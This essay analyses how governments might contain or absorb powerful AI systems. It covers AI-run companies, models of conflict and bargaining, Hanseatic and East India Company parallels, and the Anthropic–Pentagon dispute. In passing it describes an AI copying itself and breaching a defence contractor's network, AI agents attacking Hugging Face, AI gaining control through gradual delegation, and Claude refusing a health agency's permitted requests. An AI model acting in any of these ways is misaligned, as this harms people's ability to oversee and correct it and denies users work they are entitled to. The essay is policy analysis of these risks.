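An AI system might not need new legal rights if it could use a company's. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how American law might already allow this. A person sets up a limited liability company, signs an agreement that the company will do whatever a particular program decides, and then resigns, leaving it with no human members. The company can still own property and make contracts. Some states dissolve a company that has had no members for a certain time, but two such companies could avoid this by owning each other.

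A court might not accept the arrangement. The company would also need a bank willing to deal with it, and people to do whatever the software couldn't. But since the company would be the legal person and the software would only make its decisions, "legal personhood for AI" may be the wrong thing to watch for.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, argued in 2018 that companies without human controllers would be most useful for crime, because nobody inside them could go to prison. He also thought they would be very hard to prevent. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can avoid one jurisdiction's rules by moving to another.

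*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion, that the law should create AI-run companies and make them easy to identify. In its example, someone asks an AI system to speed up a slow internet connection. The system makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' systems. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the person's house has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the systems no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one broke the law.

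One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. The company acts only through its digital certificate, which the owner gives to an AI manager. The manager can pass limited permissions to other systems. A victim can therefore trace every action to a company with assets and an identifiable human owner. The AI systems have a reason to avoid fines because they need the company's money and computing power for their own goals.

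This would help the state, since it could impose a small fine for a small offence instead of having to choose between doing nothing and shutting the system down. But if the human owner can take out all the profits whenever she likes, the AI manager has little to lose and so little reason to obey the law. If she can't, the AI system has gained something close to property of its own.

Arbel and colleagues also expect competition to eliminate A-corps whose managers let other systems misuse their resources. The survivors would be companies whose AI systems pursue one coherent set of goals. They would be easier to deter with fines, but also more united opponents if their goals conflicted with people's.

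Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals and the natural environment, and Utah passed a similar one in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property or managing companies. Denying personhood alone wouldn't prevent Bayern's arrangement, because the software in it never becomes a legal person. A ban on AI managers would formally prevent it, but a company could still have a human director who signs whatever the software recommends.

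LoPucki's worry that companies could move elsewhere applies to all such laws. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments can set conditions for access to American customers and to computing power, and that a company can't avoid those conditions by registering abroad.

### Conflict, bargain or absorption

AI could gain control without fighting or bargaining for it, for example if a director signs whatever the software recommends. The model of conflict helps explain why people might let this happen, since resisting may no longer be worthwhile by the time the danger is obvious. Suppose the state has already let the AI system's chance of winning reach 0.6, leaving the state a 0.4 chance. A fight over both periods is then worth only 0.4 × 200 − 10 = 70 to the state. The state can get 90 by bargaining now, even if the AI system will be certain to win in the second period, so it doesn't fight.

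| Outcome | What makes it more likely | What makes it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Open conflict | A sudden rise in the AI system's power; a big advantage in striking first; goals that leave little to trade | A costly fight; hidden copies that would survive one |
| Bargain | Slow changes in power; many small trades; courts that outlast any single dispute | Impatience; fear of an attack; AI systems that no longer need people |
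| Absorption | AI systems that are useful to the people who could stop them; gradual delegation | Officials and managers who can still do the work themselves; accidents that lead to lasting rules |

Open conflict requires the most of the AI system, which must have a goal it would risk destruction to achieve and must become a threat faster than people can adjust. Absorption doesn't require it to have a goal at all. I therefore think absorption is the most likely of the three while AI systems remain profitable and mostly obedient. That would change if they suddenly became able to do much more without people's help.

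### Two sides, or many?

Fearon wrote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate name for his subject. He left out cases where leaders gain from a war while others suffer its harms, although he thought these cases were very important. Salib and Goldstein similarly treat all humans as one player and all AI systems as another. They suggest that treating AI systems as one player may be realistic for the first very capable system, because copies of it with identical goals could act together.

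It is less realistic for people. In the worked example, the state gains 10 by fighting when the AI system's chance of winning later is 0.7. But suppose the company that owns the system makes the decision, and the company receives all the benefits in the first period and a tenth of those in the second. Waiting is worth 100 + 4 = 104 to the company. Fighting is worth at most 0.8 × 110 = 88, even if somebody else pays for it. The company will leave the system running, although the country as a whole would gain from fighting.

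A company could also start a fight that the rest of the country would have avoided because, as Salib and Goldstein point out, the company gets most of the benefit of replacing a disobedient system, while everybody shares the risk that the system will retaliate. Competition with other states could make a state more cautious. If shutting down its AI systems also meant losing 15 by falling behind a foreign competitor, fighting would be worth 135, and the state would wait.

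Divisions among AI systems would help the state. Suppose some of them would report a planned attack in return for computing time, and their willingness to do so reduced the AI side's later chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.5. Waiting would then be worth up to 160 to the state, and it would have no reason to strike first. None of the agents in the Hugging Face attack alerted a human, but nobody had offered them a reward for doing so.

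Divided sides also find it harder to make credible promises. Powell describes wars that a united state would have avoided, which happen only because factions within the state can't commit to sharing its resources. A government that granted AI systems property rights couldn't bind the next government, let alone a company in another country. An AI system might keep its promises until its developers retrained it, but the new version might not honour them.

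## What earlier contests between kinds of organisation show, and how governments and AI companies stand now

Medieval kings had a similar difficulty with the Hanseatic League, an alliance of 160 to 200 trading towns that controlled most of northern Europe's commerce. A king who signed a treaty with the league couldn't tell which towns would keep it. The league was rich enough to fight wars with Denmark, England, Holland and Sweden. Venice, an Italian city-state, collected 60 per cent more revenue than the kingdom of France in the mid-fifteenth century. Yet by about 1650, territorial states like France had overtaken both the league and the Italian city-states. How they did so may help us judge whether today's states could hold off or absorb another new kind of rival.

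### Why territorial states won

*Institutional Selection in International Relations* (Hendrik Spruyt, 1994) argues that size and skill at war aren't enough to explain why states prevailed over other kinds of organisation. Spruyt makes the same case at greater length in his book *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors*. By some estimates Genoa could raise 40,000 soldiers in 1295, while France's standing army in the mid-fifteenth century had about 14,000. The Dutch Republic, a leading power of the seventeenth century, had no more people than Venice. Many tiny German principalities also survived into the nineteenth century, which is hard to explain if only strength counted.

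Spruyt thinks states competed well because each had a ruler who could overrule local interests. Kings who taxed trade gained when it was easier. French kings reduced the number of mints from about 300 to 30 by the early fourteenth century, and English kings ordered their subjects to use London's weights and measures. The league had no such ruler. Its towns kept their own coins and measures, often because they profited from the confusion, and some stayed out of wars that the others were fighting. The league relied on family ties to keep merchants honest, and a merchant who went into business with an outsider could be punished with the loss of two fingers.

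A ruler could also make promises on behalf of everyone in his territory. When the league made peace with England in 1437, its Prussian towns refused to sign, but the league insisted that they receive the benefits anyway. In the sixteenth century, English negotiators asked for a list of member towns to tell which ships were entitled to special treatment. The league refused, fearing that England would make separate deals with its members. If each of 160 towns independently had a 99 per cent chance of keeping a treaty, the chance that all of them would keep it would be only about 20 per cent.

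German princes then copied the administration that had worked for the territorial states, and towns left the Hanseatic League for a prince's protection or set themselves up as small states. At the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the princes refused to recognise the league but let Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck take part as separate cities. Each city was weaker than the league, so the princes can't have been judging by strength alone. Spruyt argues that states preferred to deal with bodies like themselves, which had borders and somebody in charge. But the league was already weak by then, and he accepts that it would have been hard to exclude in its prime.

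The Italian city-states had borders, and their leading cities represented the whole territory abroad, so other states accepted them. Their weakness was internal. Venice kept troops in the towns it ruled and seems to have held back some of their industries to protect its own. Venice declined slowly and survived until Napoleon's time.

The Dutch Republic is a problem for Spruyt's argument because it became a great power without a formal sovereign. He replies that Amsterdam ran the country in practice. But if an informal leader can take the place of a formal sovereign, it is harder to say in advance which organisations should fail. He also grants that other factors may have hurt the Hanseatic League, including new trade routes and the migration of the herring its merchants sold.

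If he is even partly right, competition rewarded organisations that could make and keep promises. An AI system with thousands of copies and no clear owner would seem to a government much as the league seemed to those English negotiators. Arbel and colleagues propose making AI systems act through identifiable companies, which resembles the list that the English wanted. A government could refuse to deal with any system that stayed outside the scheme, but that would hurt only a system that needed something from the government, as the league needed its trading privileges in England.

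### A company with an army

The East India Company is a closer parallel to an AI company, because it was a private business that grew powerful with a state's permission. In *Outsourcing Empire*, Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman (2020) argue that such businesses, which they call company-states, drove European expansion more than states did. Company-states were trading firms run for profit, whose charters gave them the power to wage war, make peace and govern (Historiografija.hr, *J. C. Sharman, Andrew Phillips, “Outsourcing Empire”*). The East India Company was India's colonial ruler until just before the American Civil War, and its shares were publicly traded (Asian Review of Books, *Outsourcing Empire*).

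The company began to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765, and by the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000 men. Parliament brought it under control in steps:

| Year | What Parliament did | What gave it the opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Provided for a governor-general and a supreme court in Calcutta | The company was close to bankruptcy and needed a loan |
| 1784 | Put its political decisions under a board of ministers | More money trouble, and scandals about its rule |
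| 1813 | Ended its monopoly of trade with India, except for tea | Its charter was due for renewal |
| 1833 | Ended its remaining trade and left it to govern | Its charter was due for renewal |
| 1858 | Transferred its territory and army to the Crown | The Indian rebellion of 1857 |

Parliament's strongest means of control was the East India Company's charter, which expired every twenty years. The company had no legal right to exist without Parliament's consent, and its directors and most of its shareholders lived in Britain, so Parliament didn't have to defeat its army of 200,000. Parliament could also act against individuals. It impeached Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, and although the Lords acquitted him, the trial lasted seven years.

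The company used its own influence in return. Many members of Parliament owned its shares, and in 1783 it campaigned against a stricter bill, which failed after George III let it be known that he would regard any lord who voted for it as an enemy. So Parliament succeeded mainly when the company was short of money or had just suffered a disaster. Parliament also acted late, after millions of people in Bengal had died in the famine of 1770 while the company went on collecting taxes.

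Absorbing the company also helped Indians much less than it helped the British government. The Crown kept most of the officials and ruled the same territory, and Indians still had no vote on who governed them. A state can absorb a powerful rival without giving the people it ruled any more say in their government.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI companies have no armies, but one of them, Anthropic, has already been in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the American military may use its models. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop its limits on military use and accept "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to remove most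 of the limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its limits on Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from the Pentagon and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats make more sense as bargaining, since taken literally they contradict each other. As Judge Rita Lin later observed, the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

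Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even if unrelated to the military. The Pentagon kept negotiating, and told Anthropic "we are very close here".

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. But in September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the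 law was about "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse some military tasks.

This is close to the predictive test of agency, because the majority asked what the company might do and set its motives aside. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

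On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

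### Who gave way?

Neither side has given way on the last two limits. The Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, and that the company raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November. The East India Company accepted Parliament's terms in 1773 because it needed a loan, and a company that can raise that much from investors is in a much stronger position.

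Anthropic is still exposed to what officials say about it. The day after its listing, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on television that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the shares were falling at the time, though new shares often swing widely and we can't tell how much his remark contributed.

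The American state didn't behave like a single agent either. While Hegseth was trying to shut Anthropic out, the armed forces used its models in the war with Iran, and officials were discussing how to work with the company on its new model, Mythos. A single actor that really believed Anthropic might sabotage its software would have done neither. The state's behaviour looks like Allison's third model of government decisions, in which officials with different aims bargain.

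Anthropic's behaviour is harder to interpret. A company that cared only about this year's profit would probably have signed, but one that took a longer view might have refused if it expected the limits to attract customers or keep its staff. Hegseth saw the limits as a claim to power, and said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. That veto would have been weak, because Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means to enforce the limits. The company also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, which a company trying to maximise its power would have had little reason to do.

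Hegseth could make his threats because he had other suppliers. The king of Denmark weakened the Hanseatic League in a similar way, by claiming that privileges he had granted to all its towns belonged only to some. The excluded towns wrongly concluded that the favoured ones had made a private deal. AI companies that compete for contracts could also be divided like this, although employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

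OpenAI's Pentagon contracts make the dispute more puzzling. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, they also rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If so, the Pentagon agreed to limits very similar to those it punished another company for requesting. The contracts may define these uses differently or let the Pentagon decide when a limit applies. Lin's explanation was that the government wanted to make an example of a company that had criticised it in public.

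### Lawsuits, fines and promises

Most governments have less to offer AI companies than the Pentagon does, so they rely more on the law. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over how it tests its models, and Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI called the suit unfair. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating several AI companies, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters in September. Investigators can force a company to hand over documents long before anyone decides whether it broke the law.

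Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. A company that expected to gain €2 billion by ignoring a rule might pay the fine, unless it feared losing its European customers. The fine therefore puts more pressure on a company that sells a lot in Europe than on one that could leave.

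In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord in which the companies accept internal controls and an outside auditor. The Associated Press called it an accord to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court. The companies gave up some privacy, but they may have gained more if the accord makes binding rules less likely. The auditor's findings could still influence what the companies do if they reach the public or the companies' insurers.

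Companies also try to shape rules before they take effect. OpenAI wrote to California's governor in October to support requiring "effective shutdown controls" and annual independent audits. Its motive could be safety, but it could also be profit, since a large company can afford audits more easily than a small rival. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, has called technical kill switches redundant. If she is right, OpenAI would concede little by accepting the shutdown requirement.

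People and companies in the AI industry are funding campaigns both for and against AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour regulation. Leading the Future, which campaigns against much of that regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers that included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman's donations are weak evidence about what OpenAI wants, because he gave the money himself. Anthropic's donation is better evidence about what a company wants, because it came from the company. The rules it supported would raise Anthropic's own costs but also its competitors', and Schaffer's model of spite predicts that a company might accept such a trade.

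| | The government's lever | Who has yielded so far |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and Anthropic | Cancelled contracts, and a ban on using Claude in contractors' Pentagon work | Anthropic on most limits before the break; neither side on the last two |
| Pentagon and OpenAI | Contracts | The Pentagon accepted some limits, by OpenAI's account |
| California and OpenAI | A lawsuit | Neither |
| Federal Trade Commission and several AI companies | An investigation | Not yet clear |
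| European Commission and AI companies | Fines | Not yet clear |
| White House and six companies | A voluntary accord | The companies accepted auditors; the government accepted promises it can't enforce |

Governments have been able to do real harm to AI companies, and no company has ignored them. Anthropic went to court and offered to help with the handover, as we would expect of an organisation that needs judges, customers and banks. The courts also restrained the government. A company that could lose contracts to a rival and can appeal to a judge has good reasons to keep to the rules in a dispute.

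### What a state could do to people

All these rivals consisted of people whom a state could tax, jail or hire. The league broke up because merchants in its towns could do better under a prince. The Crown absorbed the East India Company by taking on its soldiers and officials, but even that required some consent. When the government transferred the company's European troops to the Crown without asking them, many protested, and thousands chose to go home.

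None of this applies easily to an AI system that acts for itself. A state can tax a company that such a system runs, but the threat of tax works only if the system cares about the money. The state can switch the system off, the nearest equivalent of prison, but many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face readily gave up their survival once they expected to fail. The state could try to hire the system by offering it computing time, but officials would have to guess whether the system wanted it.

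The earlier contests were also slow. Parliament took 85 years to get from its first serious law on the East India Company to taking over its territory, and it learned from its mistakes each time the charter came up for renewal. An AI company can replace its models several times in one year, so a law that suits this year's models may not suit the next ones. Governments might need to review an AI company's licence every year, rather than every twenty years as Parliament did with the Company's charter.

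For now, governments can usually influence AI systems through the people who make them. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, America's public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests even though the agency had every right to use the software. Anthropic's staff then worked with the agency and its suppliers to resolve the problem. That solution depended on people who knew how to change what the system did and were willing to help. If the staff had relied on another AI system to make the change, the government would have needed that system to cooperate too.
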